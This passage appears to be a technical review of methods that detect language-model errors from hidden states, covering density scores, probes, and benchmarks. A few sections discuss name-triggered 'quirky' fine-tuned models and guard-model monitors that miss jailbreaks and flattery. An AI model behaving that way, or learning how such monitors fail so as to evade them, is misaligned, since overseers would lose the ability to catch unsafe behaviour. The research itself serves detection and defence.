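Reversing the Mahalanobis distance would have given an average AUROC of 0.73 on RAGTruth, higher than any of the 46 scores achieved. But a developer would need labelled answers to know to reverse it, and reversing it would not help with PreciseWikiQA.

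Another weakness is that there are too few reference answers to estimate the full covariance. Hidden states in Mistral 7B and the smaller Llama 2 have 4,096 dimensions, but 1,000 answers can vary around their mean in at most 999 directions. The fitted covariance contains no information about the other 3,000 or so. Depending on how the software handles those directions, small deviations along them can dominate a new answer's distance.

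Results from a hybrid score called HUQ-MD suggest that this happened. Like the combined score that Ren and colleagues used for summaries, HUQ-MD merges the percentile ranks of perplexity and Mahalanobis distance, here measured against the training answers. On all four tasks, its average AUROC equalled that of perplexity alone to two decimal places. This would be expected if nearly every new answer had a larger distance than nearly all the training answers, because the new answers' distances would then all have about the same percentile rank.

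### The prediction rejection ratio

Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, had already found that most density scores did poorly on all four of their question-answering datasets. They measured success by the prediction rejection ratio, which also works for outputs such as summaries, whose quality is a matter of degree.

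Suppose a model gives ten answers, seven right and three wrong. A developer discards them one at a time, from most to least uncertain according to a score, and at each step records the share of right answers among those left. A perfect score would rank the three wrong answers first. Score A ranks them 1st, 3rd and 6th, and score B ranks them 1st, 2nd and 10th.

| Answers discarded | Right among the rest, score A | Score B | Perfect score |
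|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| 2 | 75% | 88% | 88% |
| 3 | 86% | 86% | 100% |
| 4 | 83% | 83% | 100% |
| 5 | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| 7 | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 9 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Average | 87.2% | 67.6% | 93.5% |

Discarding at random would leave 70% right on average at every step. The ratio compares the gain from a score with the largest possible gain:

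prediction rejection ratio = (average for the score − average for random discarding) / (average for a perfect score − average for random discarding).

For score A the ratio is (87.2 − 70)/(93.5 − 70) = 0.73. For score B it is −0.10, slightly worse than random, even though B ranks two of the three wrong answers as the least confident and has an AUROC of 0.67, which is better than guessing. The ratio is low because B gives its highest confidence to the third wrong answer, which remains until the end and lowers the average at every step. The effect is extreme with only ten answers, but the ratio generally penalises confident errors more heavily than AUROC does.

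Vashurin and colleagues tested Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B on question answering, translation and summarisation. For answers of 7 to 24 characters, sequence probability had a ratio of 0.67 and Mahalanobis distance had a ratio of −0.48. For the longest answers, the ratios were 0.26 and −0.14. Relative Mahalanobis distance stayed between −0.14 and 0.14 at every length. HUQ-MD, an exception among the density methods, did well on question answering, but half of it is not a density score.

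### Scoring each token separately

Vazhentsev and colleagues responded by changing both the distance and the reference data. The full version of their method works as follows:

1. Collect the model's answers to a set of training questions and grade them. Depending on the dataset, the grade comes from an exact match with the correct answer or from AlignScore, a trained model that estimates how well one text supports another.
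2. Divide the questions into two parts. From the first part, keep only the good answers: fully correct ones, or those with an AlignScore above 0.3. At every layer, fit a Gaussian to the hidden states of their tokens.
3. For each answer in the second part, compute the distance of every token at every layer and average over the tokens. This leaves one number per layer. The relative version also subtracts the distance to background data.
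4. Reduce these numbers to their ten main directions of variation, or principal components, because distances at different layers are strongly correlated.
5. Fit a linear regression that predicts the quality of an answer from the ten components and, optionally, its sequence probability.
6. Fit the Gaussians again using the good answers from both parts.

A new answer then gets a predicted quality, and the developer can withhold the answers with the lowest predictions.

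Hofmann and colleagues showed that averaging the hidden states first can hide differences between texts. Averaging the token distances instead preserves some of these differences, because the result also reflects how widely the tokens are spread around their average. Scoring individual tokens also provides far more reference data. A thousand answers of 50 tokens each give 50,000 vectors, enough to vary in all 4,096 dimensions, although tokens from the same answer are not independent.

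The team tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on eleven datasets. Whole-answer distances usually had prediction rejection ratios near or below zero, whichever layer they came from. They were informative only on the school mathematics problems of GSM8k, where they still did no better than sequence probability. Token distances did better on every dataset except one made up of dialogue summaries, and they usually worked best at the middle layers.

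Restricting the reference data to good answers helped consistently. It raised the ratio most, by 0.2 to 0.3, on MedQUAD (medical questions) and TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions).

The next table gives prediction rejection ratios for Llama 3.1 8B on seven of the datasets, using the relative distance. The probe is SAPLMA, a small neural network trained to recognise errors from the hidden states of one middle layer.

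| Dataset | Sequence probability | Probe | Regression on distances | Regression on distances and sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQUAD (medicine) | 0.356 | 0.490 | 0.559 | 0.575 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.277 | 0.112 | 0.251 | 0.353 |
| CoQA (reading comprehension) | 0.450 | 0.082 | 0.324 | 0.419 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.582 | 0.388 | 0.542 | 0.542 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.687 | 0.522 | 0.394 | 0.702 |
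| GSM8k (mathematics) | 0.380 | 0.598 | 0.606 | 0.642 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.405 | 0.481 | 0.504 | 0.816 |

The version with sequence probability had the best average rank of the 14 methods in the main comparison. It added 5–8% to the computing time, whereas methods that sample several answers added 315–700%. For most datasets, 200 to 500 graded answers worked nearly as well as several thousand.

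However, the distances helped much more on some datasets than on others. On MMLU, combining them with sequence probability doubled the ratio. TriviaQA comes closest to testing what the model knows, because it asks for facts without supplying a text that contains them. On TriviaQA, the distances alone did much worse than sequence probability, and combining the two raised the ratio by only 0.015.

The results were similar for individual claims written by Mistral 7B. The distance method detected false claims with an AUROC of 0.647, compared with 0.716 for claim-conditioned probability. The best combination of the two reached 0.750.

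### Correctness labels or density?

This method uses correctness labels twice, first to select the reference answers and then to train the regression. Without the selection, the token distances scored as much as 0.2 to 0.3 lower, so part of what looks like a density signal comes from the labels. The regression then learns which layers matter and whether a larger distance there goes with better or worse answers, so even a distance that ranks errors backwards can be useful.

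The comparison with the probe is evidence that density also contributes something. Both methods learned from labelled answers, but the regression on distances had a higher ratio in 13 of 16 comparisons across the eleven datasets, some of which used two measures of quality. The regression had less opportunity to overfit because it had ten inputs rather than thousands. But it also used all the layers and tokens, while the probe used a single layer, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of using distances.

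Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation*, use labels more openly. Their method, PALE, avoids human grading by having a language model write both a truthful and a hallucinated answer to each training question. A verification step filters the results. PALE then fits one Gaussian to the hidden states of the truthful examples and another to those of the hallucinated ones, and compares a new answer's distances to the two:

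score = distance to truthful examples − distance to hallucinated examples.

Written this way, a higher score means the answer is more likely to be a hallucination. (The paper's formula has the opposite sign, which does not match its explanation.)

The score ranks answers by the ratio of two densities, as a detector based on Bayes' rule would. The match is approximate because PALE keeps only the five main directions of each set of examples. The exact version is quadratic discriminant analysis, a standard classifier that learns from labelled examples. PALE is therefore close to a probe in which Gaussians determine the shape of the boundary between the two classes.

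Its results also depended on having both truthful and hallucinated examples. On TruthfulQA, using both gave an average AUROC 11.7% higher than using only truthful examples and 39.0% higher than using only hallucinated ones. A single Gaussian fitted to hallucinations may have worked so poorly by itself because there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. On all four datasets tested, the Gaussians did better than a classifier trained directly to separate the two classes.

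With Llama 3.1, PALE's AUROC ranged from 0.579 on CoQA to 0.853 on TyDi QA, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. It beat perplexity on three of the four datasets, but on CoQA perplexity did better, at 0.698. On TruthfulQA, asking the model to evaluate its own answer gave 0.818, compared with 0.732 for PALE. With Qwen 2.5, PALE was the best method on all four datasets. Hallucinations written on request may not resemble the mistakes a model makes by accident, and the difference may vary by model and dataset.

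### Moving a detector to another dataset

A method trained on labelled answers to recognise errors may learn features specific to those answers. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested this by training on all their datasets except one and testing on the one left out. The score of the regression on distances and sequence probability fell from 0.575 to 0.304 on MedQUAD and from 0.353 to 0.122 on TruthfulQA. On both, it did worse than sequence probability alone, which needs no training. Its score dropped less on MMLU, from 0.816 to 0.681, and improved slightly on SciQ. The probe's score fell to 0.129 or lower on all four datasets.

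A hybrid that combined the distance regression's predictions with sequence probability by rank was more robust. On MedQUAD and TruthfulQA, its ratios were within 0.01 of sequence probability's, so the distances made almost no difference. But it reached 0.644 on SciQ and 0.770 on MMLU, compared with 0.582 and 0.405 for sequence probability. The MMLU result is surprising because the training data contained no multiple-choice questions, and it is the study's best evidence that the distances can capture something general.

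Dubanowska and colleagues found no such exception. Using the smaller Llama 2, they trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth: ReDeEP, SAPLMA, a logistic regression, a random forest and a classifier that used features from sparse autoencoders. When tested on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about passages, the detectors had AUROCs between 0.485 and 0.552. Training on SQuAD and testing on RAGTruth, or moving between RAGTruth's three tasks, also caused large drops in performance.

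The rule that flagged every data-to-text answer helps explain why. Data-to-text prompts contain structured data in JSON format, and a simple probe on the final layer identified these prompts perfectly. A detector trained on the mixture can therefore score well by recognising JSON, but this doesn't help on SQuAD, which has no JSON prompts. The problem also appeared when each task was scored separately. ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.732 on the mixture but only 0.395 on data-to-text, 0.577 on summaries and 0.636 on questions.

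None of these detectors used Mahalanobis distance, so the study does not test density directly. PALE appeared to transfer better, averaging about 72% when trained on one dataset and tested on another. But all four of its datasets consist of questions with fairly short answers, so moving between them is an easier test than moving from RAGTruth's mixture to SQuAD.

### What hidden states add to the output

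A detector can also work well and still be redundant, because a model's output already contains many clues to its reliability, such as token probabilities and how much the answer varies when the model tries again. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured how much hidden states add to a detector that already uses all of these clues.

The researchers built a baseline from five kinds of information: the answer itself, its form, its text, the prompt, and a group of signals from generation that included token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. They trained a separate logistic regression on each kind and another to combine the predictions. They then added a sixth regression, trained on hidden states, and compared AUROCs before and after on two cybersecurity tasks with Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the recall task, the model named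 the catalogue identifier of an attack technique or software weakness from its description, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that did not exist. The other task was multiple choice.

| Model and task | Output only | Hidden states only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Llama, recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 |
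| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 |

In the recall task, hidden states looked like an excellent detector when tested alone, but they added only 0.004 AUROC with Llama and less with Qwen. A better method of reading Qwen's hidden states raised their standalone AUROC to 0.978, but the gain from adding them rose to only 0.004.

The baseline had an advantage because the same identifiers could appear in both the training and the test data. Knowing which identifier Qwen had written was enough for an AUROC of 0.983. A detector could reach this score by memorising which identifiers were false, so the result may not hold for identifiers it has never seen.

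The multiple-choice task left more room for improvement. Hidden states alone beat the baseline with both models, but most of the information in them was also in the output. Llama's gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039 when the baseline included its full written response instead of only the option it had chosen. Removing the generation signals from the baseline made hidden states look more valuable but made the combined detector worse.

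All these gains came from classifiers trained on labelled errors, so a density score fitted without labels might add less.

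## Better density models of language model activations

Most of the density scores so far used Gaussians, and a single Gaussian may be too crude for the hidden states, or activations, of a language model. A Gaussian has only one peak, while hidden states may form many clusters. If two clusters lie on either side of the mean, the Gaussian gives the empty space between them the highest density. If wrong answers tended to come from such gaps, a more flexible density model would detect errors that Mahalanobis distance misses.

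### A diffusion model of hidden states

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a much more flexible model, which they call a Generative Latent Prior (GLP). It is a diffusion model like those that generate images, but it generates hidden states. Its training method, flow matching, takes a real hidden state z₀ and a vector of random Gaussian noise ε and mixes them:

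z_t = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · ε, with t between 0 and 1.

The network receives the mixture z_t and t, and has to predict the velocity u = ε − z₀, which points from the hidden state to the noise. Suppose one feature has the value 4 in the hidden state and −2 in the noise. At t = 0.25 the mixture is 2.5, and the correct velocity is −6. Other pairs of values could also have produced 2.5, so the best prediction is the average velocity over all of them, weighted by how common they are. In this way the network learns which hidden states are common. To generate a new hidden state, it starts from pure noise at t = 1 and follows the predicted velocities backwards to t = 0.

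The training data were one billion hidden states, one per token, from the middle layer of a Llama model as it processed web pages. The researchers trained versions of GLP with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and a 3.4-billion-parameter version for Llama 3.1 8B. As computing power increased, the training error fell smoothly towards an estimated floor, and each 60-fold increase halved the remaining gap.

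Generated hidden states also became more like real ones as GLP grew, according to the Fréchet distance. But this measure compares only means and covariances, so a single Gaussian that matched both would also score well. A more demanding test mixed real hidden states with equal parts noise, had GLP restore them, and put the restored versions back into Llama 3.1 8B. This raised the language model's prediction error by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder.

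The researchers used GLP for two purposes, and both worked better when GLP had more training. The first was steering, which changes a model's output by adding a vector for a concept to its hidden states. Large additions produce unnatural hidden states and garbled text, such as "the determination of the method for the determination of the method". Adding noise to the altered states and then removing it with GLP made the text more fluent without weakening the concept. The second was finding single units that respond to a concept such as baseball. Across 113 classification tasks, the best units inside GLP had an average AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.82 for the best neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.

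Neither use requires the probability of an individual hidden state, and Luo and colleagues did not test GLP as a signal of missing knowledge. They only suggest, as future work, that a high error might flag unusual activations. The steering results are not indirect evidence that GLP can detect missing knowledge, because steering produces hidden states that the language model would not compute by itself, whereas a hallucination comes from the model's ordinary computation. GLP also models each token separately, so it cannot detect an unusual combination of ordinary tokens.

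One can calculate an exact likelihood from a flow-matching model by tracking how much the flow stretches space along the path from noise to data. *FlowGuard* (2026) uses this likelihood to detect artificial queries meant to copy a security system. The paper warns that developers must check for each model and dataset whether a low or a high likelihood indicates an unfamiliar input, and cites the failure of image generators on house numbers.

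### Models trained to follow a faulty rule

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) directly compares density models on language model activations. A quirky model answers correctly when the prompt contains one name, such as Alice, and follows a faulty rule when it contains another, such as Bob. The detector has to tell from the hidden states which behaviour is occurring, using only examples of the normal behaviour as reference data.

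The idea comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), where the task was to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's using a Gaussian fitted to Alice's easy questions. With only two names, a detector could succeed by detecting that the name was not Alice, so Johnston and colleagues used 16 names for each role. The reference data contained easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and the test used hard questions with other names from both roles. EleutherAI, the research group behind the study, had earlier reported in its *MAD research update* that detection became significantly worse with randomised names.

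The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on each task and compared several scores:

- **Mahalanobis distance** from the reference data.
- **Local outlier factor**, which compares a point's distance to its nearest neighbours with those neighbours' distances to their own. A point 3 units from its neighbours scores about 3 if they are 1 unit apart, but only about 1 if they are 3 units apart. The score therefore adapts to clusters of any shape.
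- **Unseen features**, the number of sparse-autoencoder features that are active on the new input but were never active on the reference data.
- **Flow density**, the density that a normalizing flow gives to the hidden state. The flow had learned from the original Llama model, before fine-tuning.
- **Mahalanobis distance after the flow**, which uses the flow only to transform the hidden states and then fits a Gaussian to the transformed reference data.

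The table gives AUROCs for scores combined across layers. The last column is for Mistral and the others are for Llama.

| Task | Mahalanobis | Local outlier factor | Unseen features | Flow density | Mahalanobis after flow | Mistral, local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
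| Modular addition | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| City populations | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.99 |
| Sentiment | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| Logical inference | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Science questions | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.62 |

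On arithmetic, every score except flow density was nearly perfect. On the other tasks, none of the Llama scores was much better than guessing. Llama had not learned the faulty rule for hemispheres, logical inference or science questions, so there was no change in behaviour to detect. But it had learned the rule for populations and sentiment, and the scores were little better than guessing there too.

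More flexible methods helped very little. Averaged over the tasks, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.76 with Llama and 0.85 with Mistral, compared with 0.74 and 0.82 for Mahalanobis distance. The methods also tended to succeed on the same tasks and layers. The results for Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those for unseen features.

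Flow density was the worst of these scores, with an average of 0.58, but this was not a fair test of flows. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* suggests that fine-tuning or the unusual prompts had moved the hidden states away from the data the flow had learned. When the researchers fitted a Gaussian to the flow-transformed reference data, the results were almost the same as for Mahalanobis distance without the flow. A flow trained directly on the reference data might have done better. GLP could have the same problem, since it also learned from general web text.

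The distance between the two groups of hidden states best explained the results. Johnston and colleagues measured it by dividing the squared distance between the groups' centres by the total variance. No detector they checked did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The ratio was lower for Llama than for Mistral.

The biggest improvement came from adding data. A score called quantum entropy uses the unlabelled test questions, a mixture of both behaviours, as well as the reference data, and gives more weight to directions in which the test questions vary more. It averaged 0.79 with Llama and 0.94 with Mistral. On sentiment it reached 0.79 with Llama, so the hidden states contained some information that the other scores had missed. On populations it reached only 0.54. Extra data did not guarantee success, since a likelihood ratio that used the same data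 averaged 0.83 with Mistral, hardly better than Mahalanobis distance.

Even the successes are weak evidence that density detects errors. The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, and an error detector should flag nothing in those cases. But Mahalanobis distance with Mistral had an average AUROC of 0.83 on questions where the faulty rule and the correct method agreed, and 0.79 where they disagreed. The detectors also worked very well with Mistral on modular addition, even though Mistral had barely learned the faulty rule. They seem to have detected the context set by the name more than its effect on the answer.

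### Unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour

Detecting an unusual context can still be useful. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* with guard models, which are classifiers that flag unsafe chatbot conversations. They trained them on data that excluded seven kinds of misbehaviour, then tested whether they could detect those kinds. They set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations.

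A guard model based on Gemma 2 9B caught 31.3% of unsafe conversations, averaged over seven kinds. Adding the Mahalanobis distance of its hidden states from those for safe conversations raised the average to 38.1%. For jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, the share caught rose from 46.3% to 64.7%. But the combination caught only 1.8% of conversations in which the chatbot wrote insecure code.

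The combination also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili. A more accurate density model would not have solved this, because the reference data contained no Swahili, so the density of Swahili conversations really was low. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference data cut this false alarm rate to 7.6% without lowering the average share of unsafe conversations caught.

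When the researchers plotted the hidden states of a larger guard model, ordinary conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Distance helped least with misbehaviour that fell on the same line, such as extreme flattery. The hidden states of those conversations were not unusual, even though the conversations were new to the guard model.

### When right and wrong answers overlap

If right and wrong answers produce overlapping hidden states, even a perfect density model cannot separate them. Suppose a single feature follows N(0, 1) for right answers and N(1, 1) for wrong ones, and half of all answers are wrong. A perfect model of all the answers would learn

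p(h) = ½ · p_right(h) + ½ · p_wrong(h).

This density is highest at 0.5 and falls equally on both sides, so it is the same at −1 and at 2. But the chance that an answer is wrong is 18% at −1 and 82% at 2. The density does not reflect this difference because it adds the two groups together.

The next table compares three scores for detecting wrong answers in this example. All of them use the true distributions, with no estimation error.

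| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Low density among all answers | 0.50 |
| Low density among right answers | 0.64 |
| Ratio of the wrong-answer density to the right-answer density | 0.76 |

No score computed from this feature can do better than 0.76, because the two groups overlap. If they overlapped completely, every score would perform at 0.50. The result for all answers also depends on how many are wrong, approaching 0.64 when almost none are wrong and 0.36 when almost all are.

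GLP estimates the density of all hidden states, so further improvements would bring its results closer to those in the first row of the table. Raising the limit requires a feature on which the groups overlap less, such as one from a different layer or token. Finding such a feature usually takes labelled answers.

*Hallucination as an Anomaly* (Nielsen, Cunegatti et al., 2026) reports much better results with a density model called PCNET. It compresses the final hidden state to 128 numbers with a small neural network, then scores them with a probabilistic circuit, which builds a complicated distribution by adding and multiplying simple ones. Its AUROC for detecting hallucinations on CoQA, TriviaQA and SQuAD was between 0.91 and 0.98 across four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

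However, PCNET learns from pairs of factual and hallucinated hidden states. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the compressed versions of such a pair, training minimises the average of

α · (−log p(z⁺)) + (1 − α) · max(0, γ + log p(z⁻) − log p(z⁺)),

where α sets the balance between the two terms. The left-hand term fits the density to factual states. The right-hand term is a penalty that disappears only when the factual state's log density is higher than the hallucinated state's by at least γ. Training also adjusts the compression, so it can choose features on which the two groups overlap less. PCNET is therefore closer to a classifier trained on labelled errors than to a density model that discovers them. Nor does its success clearly depend on density. With Llama 3.1 8B, HaloScope, a method that learns from unlabelled answers, scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on the same three datasets, and PCNET scored 0.97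 or 0.98.

Labels do not remove all of the overlap. PCNET's AUROC was only 0.66 to 0.81 on TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions. Cheang and colleagues found a similar limit when they separated two kinds of error made by Llama 3 8B. Existing detectors had AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93 for errors like the one about Brenda Johnston's birthplace. Their AUROCs were only about 0.48 to 0.69 for errors that come from a misleading association, like the one about Obama's, and the hidden states for these errors largely overlapped with those for correct answers.

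## Invented and obscure names: what activations reveal about familiarity

The best evidence that a model's hidden states can indicate that it doesn't know something comes from several studies of how models process unfamiliar names, such as Brenda Johnston. None of these studies relies on density. Most look for a single direction, among thousands, along which familiar and unfamiliar names differ.

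### Directions for known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, began by testing which subjects a model knew. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had Gemma 2 models complete sentences stating facts about them, such as who directed *12 Angry Men*. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They acknowledge that the labels are imperfect, since a model can correctly guess a fact about a subject it does not know.

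They then used sparse autoencoders to break the hidden state at the last token of each name into features. Each feature has its own direction, and most are inactive on any given input. To find features that mark unknown subjects, the researchers computed

separation score = share of unknown subjects on which the feature is active − share of known subjects on which it is active.

If a feature is active on 80% of unknown players and 10% of known ones, its score for players is the difference, 0.7. The researchers ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types of subject, so a feature that scored high for players but low for songs ranked low. They found features for known subjects the same way, but subtracted the unknown share from the known share.

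The best features were in the middle layers. The top unknown-entity feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and on a film called "20 Angry Men", while the top known-entity feature was active on the correct versions. Unknown-entity features were also more active on 283 song titles released after the models' knowledge cutoff. Those titles are real, so the features were not just detecting made-up names. The separation was far from perfect, however. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested the smaller model's top known-entity and unknown-entity features on 800 held-out subjects and found AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.745, respectively.

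Ferrando and colleagues then used the features to steer the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They asked it 100 questions about unknown subjects while adding a large multiple of a feature's direction to its hidden states. With the unknown-entity direction, the model refused almost every question. The known-entity direction slightly reduced refusals, and in one example it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player it otherwise declined to discuss. When the researchers altered the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction, refusals became much rarer. The features came from the base model, before chat training, so the researchers suggest that chat training made use of an existing signal.

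The mechanism may involve attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. When the model recalls a fact, some of these heads read it from the last token of the subject's name. These heads attended more strongly to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention even to known names, which would make the facts harder to retrieve.

Ferrando and colleagues searched for a separate feature to predict wrong answers. They left out refusals and compared hidden states just before right and wrong answers. The best feature in an older model, Gemma 2B, had an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it was active on passages about undisclosed details and causes still under investigation.

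### Does the model use these directions?

The steering results do not establish that the feature normally affects whether the model answers. When Che and Li re-examined this, they first repeated the steering on 400 questions about unknown subjects, and abstentions rose from 132 to 316. But the edit raised the feature's typical value from about 5 to about 118, while the highest value they saw on any unedited question was 31.7. A change that large could affect the answer through parts of the network that the feature does not normally influence.

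The researchers therefore tried values that occur naturally. On 400 new questions, the unedited model abstained 148 times. When they set the feature at the last token of the name to 15.5, a high value within its normal range, the model abstained 154 times, an increase that chance could explain. When they set it to about 118, the model abstained 196 times. This effect is smaller than in the first test, probably because the original method edits every token from the name to the end of the prompt.

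In another test, they paired questions about known subjects with similar questions about unknown ones. Across 148 pairs, Gemma abstained on 41 more of the unknown questions than of the known ones. To test whether the unknown-entity feature caused this difference, they copied its value between the questions in each pair. If it did, copying the value from the unknown question into the known one should make Gemma abstain, and copying it the other way should make Gemma answer. They ran the same test in both Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B on a simpler direction, the average hidden state for unknown subjects minus the average for known ones.

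| Value copied | Share of the difference reproduced in known questions | Share removed from unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unknown-entity feature | 12% | 7% |
| Gemma, known-entity feature | 5% | 20% |
| Gemma, difference between averages | 27% | 61% |
| Llama, difference between averages | 89% | 7% |

None of the effects in the first two rows is statistically distinguishable from zero. The simpler direction had larger effects, but they differed between models. In Llama, inserting its value was almost enough to make the model abstain, but removing it had little effect, perhaps because other parts of the network carry the same information. In Gemma, removing it had a much larger effect than inserting it.

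The known-entity feature also failed a test with alternative names. For example, the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* is better known by that name than as "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, the model was right 11.2 percentage points more often when the question used the common name. Copying one token's whole hidden state from the common name to the rare one raised accuracy by 10.6 points, nearly closing the gap. Copying only the feature's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

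Che and Li conclude that a feature can track a concept and steer a behaviour without the model using it to produce that behaviour. However, these tests edited one token at one layer. In a control experiment, erasing a direction for refusing instructions cut refusals by 5 points when done at a single token and by 45 when done everywhere. The weight change by Ferrando and colleagues also acted everywhere, so its large effect is compatible with the weak effects in these tests. The evidence that the features mark unfamiliar subjects is undisputed, but it is doubtful that either feature alone explains why Gemma abstains.

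A direction that detects unfamiliar names perfectly may be useless for steering. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 2 2B on 50 questions about invented subjects, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. A probe separated the two sets perfectly from layer 5 onwards, although the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented subjects. Adding the difference between the two sets' average hidden states to the hidden states made the model refuse less often. The sets were small and many of the names were obviously made up, which makes the perfect detection less impressive.

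### Concentrated activity in four Polish models

Brzezinka instead started from the idea that recalling a familiar subject might strongly activate a few neurons, while an unfamiliar name might produce activity spread over many. A simple measure of this spread would then detect unfamiliar names without the need to find a direction.

The study tested four Bielik models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on the names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each domain had 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names, for a total of 504 questions per model. Brzezinka asked each model, in Polish, to say in one sentence who or what each name was, and recorded the neurons' activations at the last token of the question, before the model began its answer.

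If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i in a layer, its share of the layer's activity is

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σ aⱼ²,

and the concentration of the activity is

concentration = Σ pᵢ².

Suppose a layer has four neurons. If their activations are 3, 1, 1 and 1, the shares are 9/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/12, and the concentration is 0.58. If all four activations are 2, each share is 1/4 and the concentration is 0.25. The effective number of active neurons is one divided by the concentration, which is 1.7 in the first case and 4 in the second. Brzezinka also computed the entropy of the shares, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is low when activity is concentrated.

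Both measures depend only on the vector itself, not on any reference data, so neither is a density. If the four activations were 1, 1, 1 and 3 instead, the concentration would still be 0.58, even if the fourth neuron had never been the most active on any earlier input. Multiplying every activation by 100 would also leave the concentration unchanged, though it could move the vector far outside the reference data.

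The next table gives the results for athletes. The AUROCs are for the better of the two measures at the best layer. Name length means using only the number of tokens in the name. The last two columns show how many of the 42 famous athletes the model described correctly in all five sampled answers, according to a strict and a more lenient grader.

| Model | Famous or invented? | Famous or obscure? | Famous or invented, from name length | All correct, strict | All correct, lenient |
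|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.946 | 0.989 | 0.681 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5B | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.681 | 2 | 16 |
| 7B | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.612 | 10 | 24 |
| 11B | 0.972 | 0.971 | 0.612 | 19 | 33 |

Across all four domains, the AUROC for telling famous names from invented ones was between 0.95 and 1.00. A probe did slightly better, at 0.99 to 1.00. Activations separated the two groups even in the smallest model, which could hardly describe anyone without a mistake.

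Invented athletes' names tended to have more tokens than famous ones, but length alone was a much weaker signal than the activation measures. The comparison between famous and obscure athletes is also reassuring because all of those names are real. But if the measures respond only to familiarity, obscure and invented athletes should look alike, and the measures told them apart with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82. Either the models had some familiarity with the obscure athletes or the activations also reflected how natural the names looked.

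Choosing the best of dozens of layers can make even a useless measure look good. Brzezinka tested this effect by shuffling the labels 10,000 times and choosing the best layer and measure again each time. 95% of the shuffled AUROCs were below about 0.70 to 0.72, depending on the model. When Brzezinka chose the layer and measure on half of the names and tested them on the other half, the AUROC averaged 0.93 to 0.97. The signal is therefore real, but a developer would still need some labelled names to find the right layer. The developer would also have to decide how to handle extremely large activations. The study capped the top 1%. On the smallest model, this turned out to be the most favourable of four settings, whose best AUROCs ranged from 0.89 to 0.94.

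### Famous athletes, wrong answers and almost no refusals

Brzezinka then tested whether the same measures could predict which famous athletes a model would get wrong. In the eight comparisons with at least eight athletes in each group, which covered different models and grading thresholds, the better measure's AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.78. These figures are also the best over all layers, and with only 42 names in total, they may be no better than shuffled labels would give. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.93 with no consistent pattern. Concentration could show that a model had never encountered an athlete, but not that it would get a famous one wrong.

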